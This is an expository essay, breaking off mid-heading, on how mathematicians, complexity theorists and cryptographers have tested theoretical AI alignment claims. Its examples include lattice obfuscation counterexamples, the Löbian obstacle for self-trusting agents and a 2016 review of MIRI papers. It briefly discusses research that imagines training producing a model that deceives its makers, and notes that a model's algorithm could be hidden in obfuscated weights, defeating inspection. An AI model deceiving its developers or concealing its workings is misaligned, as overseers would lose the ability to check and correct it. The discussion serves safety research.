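# How mathematicians, complexity theorists and cryptographers have criticised theoretical AI alignment research

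## What theoretical alignment research claims, and how mathematics and cryptography test claims

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most researchers in the field run experiments in which they train a model, test it and adjust the training. A smaller group works with definitions, theorems and conjectures, as theoretical computer scientists do. A research programme of this kind is a theoretical alignment agenda. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley built one around idealised reasoning. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has another, in which researchers try to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set during training.

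Since 2013, mathematicians, cryptographers and complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem requires) have examined parts of this work. Their fields have established ways to show that a claim is wrong. Alignment theory is younger, and many of its claims are about machines that nobody has built.

### From worry to theorem

A theoretical agenda depends on a chain of steps. It starts with an informal worry, for instance that a model will behave well in every test but do something catastrophic in a situation too rare to appear in any of them. Researchers then build a formal model, in which a mathematical object represents the AI system and a quantity represents the catastrophe. They prove a theorem about that model or state a conjecture, and hope that engineers can apply the result to a real system. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, follows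 these steps. It starts with the worry about rare failures, moves to conjectures on estimating how often a network fails, and ends with training the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

A critic can attack any step in the argument. The worry may be misplaced, the formal model may leave out whatever makes the real system dangerous, or the theorem may be false. Even a true theorem may be of no use to an engineer, so correctness (is the result true?) is a separate question from relevance (would it help make AI safe?). Few people can judge both. A complexity theorist may find a hole in a proof without holding any opinion about AI, and an engineer who cannot follow the proof may still see that the model ignores how networks learn.

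Often the claim is not yet exact enough for either judgement. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, described alternating between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces a model that deceives its makers. One such story is enough to reject the proposal. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) called his problem statement "incredibly imprecise" and did not expect a literal proof of safety. He took comfort from early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of secrecy. He acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because most of theoretical computer science moves through this stage quickly and nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a graph or an equation.

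### Worst cases, short proofs and unreadable programs

A few technical ideas come up whenever complexity theorists or cryptographers look at alignment work.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, and an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, the simplest version of the sorting method quicksort is fast on most shuffled lists but very slow on a list already in order. Christiano aims at the worst case, where any counterexample is "fair game, no matter how improbable", as the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* puts it. Cryptographers care about the average case because users draw their keys at random, but they like to tie it to the worst case. For some problems, they can prove that anyone able to break random keys could also solve the hardest instances, as the cryptographer Chris Peikert explains in Security Cryptography Whatever's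 *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026).

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, since a finished colouring proves that it can. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have such proofs. An example is whether every attempt to colour the map this way fails, since one successful colouring proves that the answer is no. Many general claims resemble coNP questions in that one counterexample refutes them, however hard they are to prove, and other people can often check the counterexample in minutes.

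Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can efficiently read its inner workings. A firm might, for example, distribute a program that recognises a password without letting users extract the password from the code. The version that cryptographers study most is indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) define it as requiring that, if two programs have equal size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them was obfuscated. This could be a problem for alignment. ARC concedes in its overview that if someone could hide a model's algorithm in its weights this way, reading the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

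### How cryptographers test a claim of security

Cryptographers cannot prove outright that most of their schemes are unbreakable, so they prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide such an argument into a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker and of what counts as success, an assumption that the problem is hard, and the proof itself. Ideally, someone then interprets the theorem for practitioners without overstating it. These parts correspond fairly closely to the parts of an alignment agenda, and each can fail even if the others hold.

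The proof does not establish how hard the puzzle is, and the only evidence about that comes from attempts to solve it. A recent example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the American standards institute NIST was considering for use against quantum computers. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos, after about 60 hours of work, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, on the cryptographer Matthew Green's site, traces the failure to hidden structure in the particular puzzles HAWK published; the general problem behind them has not been broken. HAWK's candidacy ended on July 29, according to the workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Its designers had also read too much into an earlier analysis, claiming that the scheme had certain additional security properties "as is". *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security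 of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted that claim by exploiting how little the verifier checks a public key. No software had to change, because no one had deployed HAWK.

### The obfuscation assumptions of 2020

A slightly older example of refutation began in 2020, when three groups of cryptographers proposed new constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation. An existing construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai rested on four well-studied assumptions, but a quantum computer would break it. The new constructions used only lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and so might resist quantum attack. However, they required new assumptions.

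They started from an older assumption called circular security. It is like assuming that if two locked boxes each contain the key to the other, publishing both does not help anyone open either. Cryptographers have built artificial encryption schemes for which this fails, but nobody has broken it for a natural one. Romain Gay and Rafael Pass proposed a stronger version, in which the encryption stays secure even if the attacker also gets hints about the random numbers it uses.

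Gay and Pass wrote the rules as a game. A challenger encrypts one of two messages, and the attacker must guess which. To give a hint, the challenger encrypts a zero using a large random matrix, the shield, and shows the attacker the result. The attacker then names a computation and its answer. The challenger runs that computation on the encrypted data and, if the answer is right, hands over the shield minus the randomness the computation produced. An attacker who already knew the answer learns nothing from it, and the shield should hide everything else. Gay and Pass proved that, for a standard encryption scheme, the hints are harmless when there are no locked boxes, but they assumed that the hints stay harmless once the boxes are public.

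In 2021 Hopkins, Jain and Lin showed in *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO* that this assumption is false for the scheme Gay and Pass had used. Their attacker chooses the computation after seeing the boxes. The computation can therefore unlock a key while everything stays encrypted, and use it to extract information about the shield. It combines that information with the secret message and multiplies the result by an encrypted zero. The answer is always zero, so the challenger always responds, but the randomness still depends on the value that was multiplied.

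To see the mark, keep only whether each number is even or odd. Let *b* be the secret bit (0 for one message, 1 for the other), *s* the shield's contribution to a hint, *t* a vector that stays the same from hint to hint, and *e* an error vector concealed in the public key. The attacker can reduce each hint to

*z* = *s* + *b*(*e*·*s*)*t* (mod 2).

If *b* = 0, then *z* equals *s*, which is random. If *b* = 1, then *e*·*z* = (*e*·*s*)(1 + *e*·*t*), which is even whenever *e*·*t* is odd. This happens about half the time, and then all the hints satisfy one common equation. The attacker does not know *e*, but with enough hints can use ordinary linear algebra to check whether such an equation exists. The resulting guess is right almost three times in four, while the assumption allowed only a negligible improvement over random guessing, which is right half the time.

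The same paper refutes a conjecture by Hoeteck Wee and Daniel Wichs. It does so by halving a number, adding the half to itself and multiplying the result by one. This leaves the number unchanged, but the noise in its encrypted form now carries information about it.

Both attacks exploit freedom in how to break a computation into elementary steps. Gay and Pass had let the attacker make that choice, while Wee and Wichs had not specified it. Hopkins and colleagues noted that the attacks had not broken the obfuscation schemes and that a narrower assumption might still hold. They described "cycles of proposals and attacks" as one way to make progress when nobody can yet build on firm assumptions.

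The cycle continued. By 2025, Hsieh and colleagues could report attacks or counterexamples against every earlier assumption in the family. They tabulated where each one leaked, then designed a new assumption without those leaks. Jain and Lin co-wrote both papers, so two of the people who broke the old proposals used what they had learned to design a new one. Researchers have had little time to attack it.

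This was possible because the claims were stated exactly. Gay and Pass, for example, defined a hint precisely enough that nobody had to ask what they meant. Even cryptographers are not always this exact. In *Evasive LWE Assumptions*, Brzuska, Ünal and Woo found that different papers stated what was nominally the same assumption in significantly different ways. The field also rewards people who refute claims. CRYPTO, one of its leading conferences, published *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025), a paper devoted to refuting all known variants of one such assumption.

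The speed of testing also matters, and mistaken critics can be refuted quickly too. In August 2026 a preprint claimed a quantum attack that would have endangered most lattice cryptography. Readers had already found substantial errors in the proof when the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever interviewed Peikert that month, and its hosts considered the attack refuted by the time the episode came out.

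### Flawed proofs, and a quarrel about them

Cryptography's record is more mixed than the 2021 episode suggests. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that turned out to contain errors, seven of them from the CRYPTO and Eurocrypt conferences. The error in the proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame working conditions more than incompetence: authors rush to meet conference deadlines, proofs sit in appendices that reviewers need not read, and nobody builds a reputation on careful refereeing.

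They also doubt that critics have enough reason to attack strange assumptions. Critics such as Hopkins and colleagues risk spending months solving the problem that a proof assumes is hard, only for the scheme's promoters to point out that the scheme itself is unbroken and produce a new proof from a slightly different problem.

Bluetooth pairing shows how people can read too much into a sound mathematical proof. When two devices pair, each displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this method. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, but compute the six digits from the *x* coordinates alone. An attacker in the middle can therefore set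 both *y* coordinates to zero without changing the digits, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key the attacker knows. Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object and used the whole point to compute the digits. In that version the numbers would not have matched, and the owner would have noticed. Koblitz and Menezes conclude that the proof didn't protect Bluetooth users because it was about a slightly different protocol.

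Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, rejected the conclusions Koblitz and Menezes drew from such cases. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called the claims in an earlier article of theirs "utterly wrong". He thought they had mistaken the source of the trouble. In his view, cryptographers since the early 1980s had changed what they chose to prove more than their use of proofs. If a designer defines security as the attacker's inability to recover the key, a scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unaltered meets the definition. The fault lies in the definition, which needs more care, and errors in proofs likewise call for more rigour.

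The argument reached a wider audience in 2007, when Koblitz described the field in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, published in the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*. Boaz Barak replied in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* that security proofs are standard mathematical proofs, no more over-hyped than those in calculus. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) disliked the critics' tone and rejected their conclusions, but granted that the earlier papers had some valid points.

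Koblitz and Menezes credit proofs with ruling out whole categories of attack and do not want to abolish them. Their sharper disagreement with Goldreich is over contrived counterexamples. Many proofs treat a hash function, a standard scrambling routine, as if it were perfectly random. Theorists have constructed schemes for which this idealisation fails, and Koblitz and Menezes find it reassuring that those schemes are so artificial. Goldreich replied that what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and that an attacker will look for the setting where it is natural. More recent work gives him some support. Dillinger (2025), in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, alerted a cryptography mailing list to an attack of this type that lets someone appear to prove knowledge they do not have.

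### Four questions about a criticism

An outside critic can refute an alignment agenda's claim only if the claim is exact enough to be wrong. If it is not, the critic can still object that it is vague or unpromising, but the agenda's researchers can always answer that they meant something else.

Critics differ in how much context they have. Jain and Lin had built a rival obfuscation scheme before they attacked the new ones. But a mathematician who receives a single alignment paper may check every line and still not know which worry it addresses or which objections its authors have already considered.

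Koblitz and Menezes distinguish several outcomes when someone finds an error in a proof. The authors may repair the proof, prove something weaker, fall back on an informal argument, or discover that the claim was false in a way that matters in practice. A research programme has other options too, such as changing its goals or carrying on as before.

The last question is what the critic could not settle. Hopkins and colleagues refuted two assumptions, but they could not determine whether lattices alone are enough for obfuscation. In alignment theory, the hardest claim to test is usually the last step of the argument, that the formal model resembles the AI systems people will build, because no proof or counterexample about the model can establish this by itself.

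## Logicians on self-trusting agents, 2013–2015

Much of MIRI's early theory concerned a machine that improves itself by writing a new version of its own program. Its designers would want it to run the new version only after establishing that this version pursues the same goal. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and Marcello Herreshoff of Google modelled this with "tiling" agents, each of which approves a successor much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They wrote the 20,000-word draft for mathematicians, according to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. In the simplest version of the model, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

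### The Löbian obstacle

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of deduction. If a formal system *S* is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can encode proofs as numbers and so express the statement "*S* proves *A*", written Prov(*A*). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*), *S* cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if *S* proves "if Prov(*A*), then *A*", then *S* proves *A*. This means *S* can prove that a proof of *A* in *S* would make *A* true only if *S* can prove *A* itself.

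Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *S* proves "if Prov(*A*), then *A*", and add the axiom that *A* is false. The enlarged system proves that *S* has no proof of *A*. This amounts to proving that the new axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that *A* is false leads to a contradiction, *S* proves *A*.

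For example, an agent might control a dam gate with three settings. It may choose a setting only after proving in *S* that the setting will not cause a flood. The agent wants to hand the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *S*.

1. By reading the successor's code, the first agent proves that the successor will choose some setting *n*, and only after finding a proof in *S* that *n* is safe.
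2. The first agent therefore knows that *S* proves "*n* is safe" for whichever *n* the successor chooses.
3. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that *n* really is safe. It needs the step from "*S* proves that *n* is safe" to "*n* is safe" for every setting the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, *S* provides this step for a setting only if *S* already proves that the setting is safe.

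Suppose the third setting would flood the valley. If *S* proves only truths, it does not prove that this setting is safe, so the first agent lacks a step it needs to approve the successor. The first agent also cannot show that the successor will never find a faulty proof that the setting is safe. That would amount to showing that *S* is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. If all three settings are provably safe, the first agent can approve the successor, but it could have picked a setting itself.

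One way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker system. An agent whose axioms include "everything *S* proves is true" can trust a successor that uses plain *S*. That successor can trust only an agent that uses a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, had been working on truth and circularity since about 2009, without AI in mind. After reading the tiling paper, he suspected that his ideas would apply. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) starts from situations in which an agent ought to be able to act but cannot. Weaver dated the paper December 20, the last day of a MIRI workshop, and thanked the participants for discussing the topic with him.

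Weaver later gave an example in a February 2014 interview with MIRI, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*. An agent wants to build a spaceship but must first prove that the ship won't blow up. It writes a program to find the proof, and the program reports success. The agent now knows that a proof exists but still can't conclude that the ship is safe. It has to check the whole proof line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

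An obvious repair is to let an agent that has proved "*A* is provable" do whatever it could do if it had proved *A*. Weaver found two cases in which this is not enough. In one, the agent proves "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without knowing which. In the other, it needs a statement about all numbers, but can prove only that each individual case has a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a system could be designed to avoid this second problem. Weaver used an argument from a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman to show that no consistent system can. The argument applies to any such system *S* and uses the statement "*g* does not encode a proof in *S* that 0 = 1". If the statement is true of a given number *g*, *S* can prove it by a finite check. If it is false, *S* is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including this one. This reasoning can be carried out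 within *S*, so *S* proves that every case is provable. If *S* could then conclude that every case is true, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Weaver's remedy was a new symbol, □, where □*A* means that *A* is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His axioms allow the step from *A* to □*A* but not the reverse. Adopting a general rule leading from □*A* to *A* would mean accepting every justification as sound, including any that relied on the rule itself. For a similar reason, his logic does not assume that "*A* or not *A*" holds when *A* contains □.

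A sentence *L* that means "*L* is not assertible" shows how the restriction works. If *L* holds, then *L* is not assertible, but the step from *A* to □*A* makes it assertible. This is a contradiction, so *L* is false. If the system also allowed the step from □*A* back to *A*, one could then infer that *L* is not assertible, which is *L* itself, and the system would be inconsistent. Without that step, the argument stops at the conclusion that *L* is false.

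Weaver then added an axiom stating that the system's other axioms are all assertible. The system can now reason about any of its own proofs line by line. The axioms are assertible, and each deduction from assertible lines yields another assertible line, so the conclusion is assertible. The system therefore proves, as a single general statement, that Prov(*A*) implies □*A*. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is □*A*, not *A*.

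Finally, Weaver let □*A* license any action that *A* licenses. The spaceship can now proceed. If the agent knows only that *A* is either true or provable, □*A* follows either way. If it knows that each instance of a general statement is provable, then each instance is assertible, and by his axioms so is the general statement.

The agent still can't conclude that the ship is safe, and acts on □*A* instead. Weaver showed, in a second theorem proved from outside the system, that if the axioms of *S* are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible. Trusting the agent therefore requires trusting *S* first. It isn't enough for *S* to be consistent, as Weaver showed with the example of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent if arithmetic is, but once enlarged it proves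 that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### Successors that act for themselves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff cared most about a successor that acts on its own judgement, as in the dam example. The first agent must then approve every decision the successor might make, and Weaver acknowledged that his rule did not cover this case. Letting the successor prove theorems but never act would reduce the problem to the one he had solved, but it would also make the successor much less useful.

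Weaver's other option was to stack the boxes. Suppose the first agent will act on □□□*B*, where *B* says that the ship won't blow up. It builds a successor that acts only after proving □□*B*. Anything the successor proves is assertible, so the first agent gets the □□□*B* it needs. The successor can build a third agent that must prove □*B*, but each new agent has one box fewer, so the chain soon ends. To make the chain endless, Weaver started with κ boxes, where κ is a "nonstandard" number, larger than every ordinary whole number, from which one can subtract 1 forever. He assumed, without proving it, that his two theorems still held for the system with κ in it. These agents also break his rule about licences, since an agent that requires two boxes will refuse three. He sketched a repair but did not pursue it.

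Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already built two endless chains of their own, which Weaver called clever but nonstandard in flavour, and he suspected that every solution would be nonstandard. By the time of the interview, Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved a theorem that made his suspicion precise. The danger is procrastination, because agents that may hand their goal to identical copies can keep passing it on without ever achieving it.

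MIRI's researchers had worked on procrastination at the December workshop and published seven quick write-ups, listed in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. In one of them, Yudkowsky argued that there is no endless list of true theories in which each proves that the next can be trusted. A reader commented that the proof needed an unstated assumption, that the list can be defined in arithmetic, and the reply accepted this. The reader also thought such lists were useless to an AI, because any list a computer can generate collapses into a single theory. The reply agreed that such lists collapse, because the first theory already contains everything the later ones prove, but denied that this made them useless. By the same reasoning, it argued, nobody should use ordinary arithmetic, since adding the statement that arithmetic is consistent always produces a stronger theory.

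Weaver's most basic criticism was of how the problem was posed. He told MIRI that "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and that researchers should look for ways to change it, but he didn't say what was missing. He preferred one of Fallenstein's existing approaches to his own.

### Probability in place of truth

Meanwhile MIRI was trying another way around Löb's theorem. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, brought the idea to a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes how the four spent the week proving that one version after another would fail. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had one that seemed to work. In March 2013 MIRI released a draft on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic and called the result a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski.

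Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with a probability, P. They asked for a reflection principle: if P(*A*) lies strictly between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(*A*) lies strictly between *a* and *b*.

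Let *G* be the sentence "P(*G*) is less than 0.3". If P(*G*) were 0.29, the system would be certain that P(*G*) is below 0.3 and therefore certain of *G*, so P(*G*) would be 1. If P(*G*) were 0.31, the system would be certain that *G* is false, so P(*G*) would be 0. Only exactly 0.3 avoids a contradiction. The system can be sure that P(*G*) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not which side of 0.3 it is on. The paper proves that some assignment of probabilities obeys the principle for all sentences at once, but the proof gives no method for computing one.

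A LessWrong reader of the draft noticed that the main theorem, as worded, covered only sentences that do not mention P. In that form it was trivial, because every probability could be 0 or 1. The proof established the stronger claim, but the statement was missing a prime mark, which the authors restored. Several readers disliked that the reflection principle holds in only one direction. One author replied that the system could locate a probability to any precision short of exactness, and that programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimals either. Another reader showed that the system's picture of P must contain infinitely small numbers, so this result, like Weaver's endless chain, depends on nonstandard numbers.

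Some of the comments raised more serious problems for the original purpose. The system is certain of each instance of the reflection principle, but one reply conceded that the system assigns probability 0 to the principle as a general statement. An agent needs general statements about its own reasoning to approve a successor in advance.

Another reader tried the theory on a simple decision. Option A pays 10 unless a certain self-referential sentence is true, and option B pays 5. The sentence has probability 0.1, so A is worth 9 on average. But the theory lets an agent that is certain to choose B believe that the sentence would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and takes B. A second commenter had found a similar problem and concluded that the principle was too weak for this use.

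Professional mathematicians helped to spread the result. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, discussed it on Google+ and at more length on his blog, and Yudkowsky linked to the Google+ discussion beneath his own post. In October Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic seminar (MIRI 2013). When Baez later wrote on Google+ about Löb's theorem while at a MIRI workshop, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked what the theorem might have to do with AI. A former workshop participant explained how it arises in a toy model of an agent that acts only on proofs, but not why a real AI would resemble that model.

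### What MIRI did with the replies

The corrections to the probability paper were quick and useful, but they did not close the main gap. When the first results came out, MIRI (2013) said it had "not yet" explored whether they could help with Löb's theorem, and Yudkowsky wrote that the obstacle remained. He wanted a version that a computer could run and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

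MIRI's own research later supplied part of this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a computable reasoner that revises its probabilities over time. If its probability for a sentence lies clearly inside a given range, the reasoner is nearly certain that it does, and its remaining doubt shrinks towards zero. The paper thus replaces the exact reflection of 2013 with certainty in the long run.

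Weaver's effect on the programme is harder to find. He had answered no to one of its questions and offered a finished tool, but the tool dealt best with permission for single actions, and MIRI mainly wanted a theory of delegation. In the interview, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked him to explain the predicate but neither disputed it nor proposed to use it. It is unclear whether anyone at MIRI tried to build on it afterwards. In January 2015 MIRI presented the subject under a new name, Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent whose intelligence makes its particular actions unpredictable. The new name emphasises the successor's intelligence, but there is no sign that Weaver's call to rethink the problem prompted the change.

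Weaver did not press the question of relevance either. When asked how such research might be useful, he agreed that it was "very theoretical" and compared it to pure mathematics, where a little of the work turns out to matter but nobody can predict which part. In 2016, reviewers commissioned by a funder were less patient with work on the obstacle.

Others have since tried to remove the Löbian obstacle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe, outside the formal system, that the system is sound, and that it can extend this belief to another agent's proofs. Work on tiling agents has also continued. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for people to join that work, asked whether researchers could avoid the obstacle by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI built on it grew more powerful.

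## The commissioned review of MIRI's papers, 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder, was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and the grant would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found its research hard to judge. The work did not always fit an academic subfield, and few people outside MIRI knew the problems well enough to assess the answers, so Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews.

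### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff, to learn what an extra researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid papers that Paul Christiano might have helped to write, because he was now one of its advisers.

One of the five, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, gave proof-checking software a way to reason about its own logic, a problem close to the Löbian obstacle. The other four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Nobody can compute the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, for instance, but a sensible reasoner would give it about a one in ten chance of being 7. They were a paper on "inductive coherence", a paper on learning from delayed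 results, an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" by Vanessa Kosoy, and a new result called logical induction.

Open Philanthropy split the questions between two groups. It asked seven computer science professors and one graduate student, none of them named, whether the arguments were sound, how new and how difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning with limited computation. Four technical advisers who knew the AI safety field considered whether the work advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more of it would reduce the risks from AI. They were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each written paper. Kosoy's draft and the papers on coherence and delayed results each had two external reviewers. The theorem-prover paper had one, because people with the right background were scarce. (That makes seven external reviewers,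 one fewer than the funder says it commissioned.)

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. Dewey, two colleagues and the advisers met for a day at the end to compare impressions.

No external reviewer saw logical induction, the result MIRI found most impressive. MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote their own reviews.

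### What MIRI expected

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the response. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and a co-author of two of the papers, estimated how likely external reviewers were to call each one "bad", "meh" or "good". *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes these forecasts alongside his replies. The reviewers did not grade on the same scale, so the outcomes below are described in words.

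| Result | Forecast: bad / meh / good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone, which few people could have reached |
| Optimal predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but neither reviewer was much impressed |
| Learning from delayed results | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little that was new, and one reviewer found gaps in the main proof |
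| Logical induction | None | No external review |

Soares's forecasts matched the general tone of the reviews. He predicted that someone would fault the paper on delayed results for ignoring standard simplifications, and one of the advisers did. He was too pessimistic about how the theorem-prover paper would be received. He was also too confident that the papers were correct, having written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws.

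MIRI warned that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If so, unfavourable reviews would be weak evidence against the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason in an email that Soares reprinted. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took a hard proof in a MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were still confused.

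This warning has some merit, since Open Philanthropy's form did ask how long a graduate student would need to obtain similar results. But it leaves an outsider with very little to judge by. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the warning but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

### Learning from results that arrive late

The most detailed criticism concerned the paper on delayed results. In that paper, a forecaster predicts the output of one computation after another. Later computations take longer, so the forecaster must make more and more predictions before learning whether each one was right. The forecaster can copy any expert on a list and wants to find the best one.

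The obvious method is to add up each expert's past errors, but this can fail when delays are long. Suppose the forecaster predicts one fair coin flip once, a second flip ten times before seeing the result, a third a hundred times, and so on. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. An honest expert who always gives heads a probability of one half loses a quarter of a point per prediction, while a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses either nothing or a full point.

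After three coins, the honest expert has lost 27.75 points in 111 predictions. If the first two coins came up tails and the third heads, the gambler has lost 11. The latest coin always accounts for about nine-tenths of the predictions, so a gambler who guesses it correctly overtakes the honest expert, even if every earlier guess was wrong.

MIRI's algorithm, EvOp, compares two experts on only some of their predictions. It picks a prediction on which they disagree and waits for the answer before picking another, so the gambler can no longer win a hundred times with one lucky coin. The paper's main theorem is that if the list contains an expert whose predictions are the best possible given the information available, EvOp's performance eventually matches that expert's. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies only in the long run, and EvOp may take an extremely long time to match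 the expert.

### The flaw in Lemma 7

To prove the theorem, the authors had to show that no rival would ever build up a large lead over the best expert by luck. This was the job of Lemma 7. Let *S*(*t*) be an upper limit on the rival's lead after *t* comparisons. For any number *M* fixed in advance, the authors could show that

Pr(*S*(*t*) ≥ *M*) ≤ e^(−*bM*),

where *b* is a positive constant, so large leads are exponentially unlikely. EvOp also deducts a small amount *c* from the rival's lead for every comparison. To stay ahead by *K* after these deductions, the rival needs *S*(*t*) to reach *K* + *ct*.

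To find out whether this could happen at any time, the paper uses the number of comparisons completed so far, *T*, in place of *t*. But *T* is random because it depends on what the experts predict and when the answers arrive, so the threshold *K* + *cT* is random too. The inequality applies only to thresholds fixed in advance.

A formula for the probability of reaching a fixed threshold can give the wrong answer if the threshold is chosen after the outcome. The chance of rolling at least a 5 on a die is one in three, and at least a 6 is one in six. If someone instead sets the threshold after each roll to whatever number came up, the roll always reaches it, but after a 6 the formula would still give one in six. The reviewer made the same point by setting *M* equal to the rival's lead. The lead is certain to be at least as large as itself, but the formula gives a probability below 1.

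The reviewer also suggested a repair, which appears with the criticism in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). First apply the inequality to each fixed value of *t*. If the rival is ever ahead by *K* after the deductions, then *S*(*t*) must have reached *K* + *ct* for at least one *t*. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

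e^(−*bK*) + e^(−*b*(*K*+*c*)) + e^(−*b*(*K*+2*c*)) + … = e^(−*bK*) / (1 − e^(−*bc*)).

The deductions make each term smaller than the last by a fixed factor, so the sum is finite. The sum shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, and is about one in 2,100 when *b* = 1, *c* = 0.1 and *K* = 10.

The same reviewer found a subtler problem in the lemma. Its definitions used the total number of comparisons that the two experts would ever undergo, which could depend on future outcomes. Knowing that a comparison takes place might then reveal something about its result. The expert that is best given what is known at the time could look worse to someone with a hint about the future. The paper also stated without proof that its quantities formed a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next step depends only on the present one.

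The reviewer concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established" from the proof as written, but suspected that considerable effort would fix it. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor confirmed in an erratum that the quantities in the lemma used only information available at the time and formed a Markov chain. MIRI added these clarifications to the paper. Soares did not mention the random threshold in his reply, but the current proof fixes *t* and adds up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had proposed.

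The theorem therefore held, as often happens when someone finds a gap in a cryptographic proof. The episode still supports paying for close reading, because MIRI had chosen this paper as one of its best and Soares had expected at most typos.

### A disagreement about gamblers

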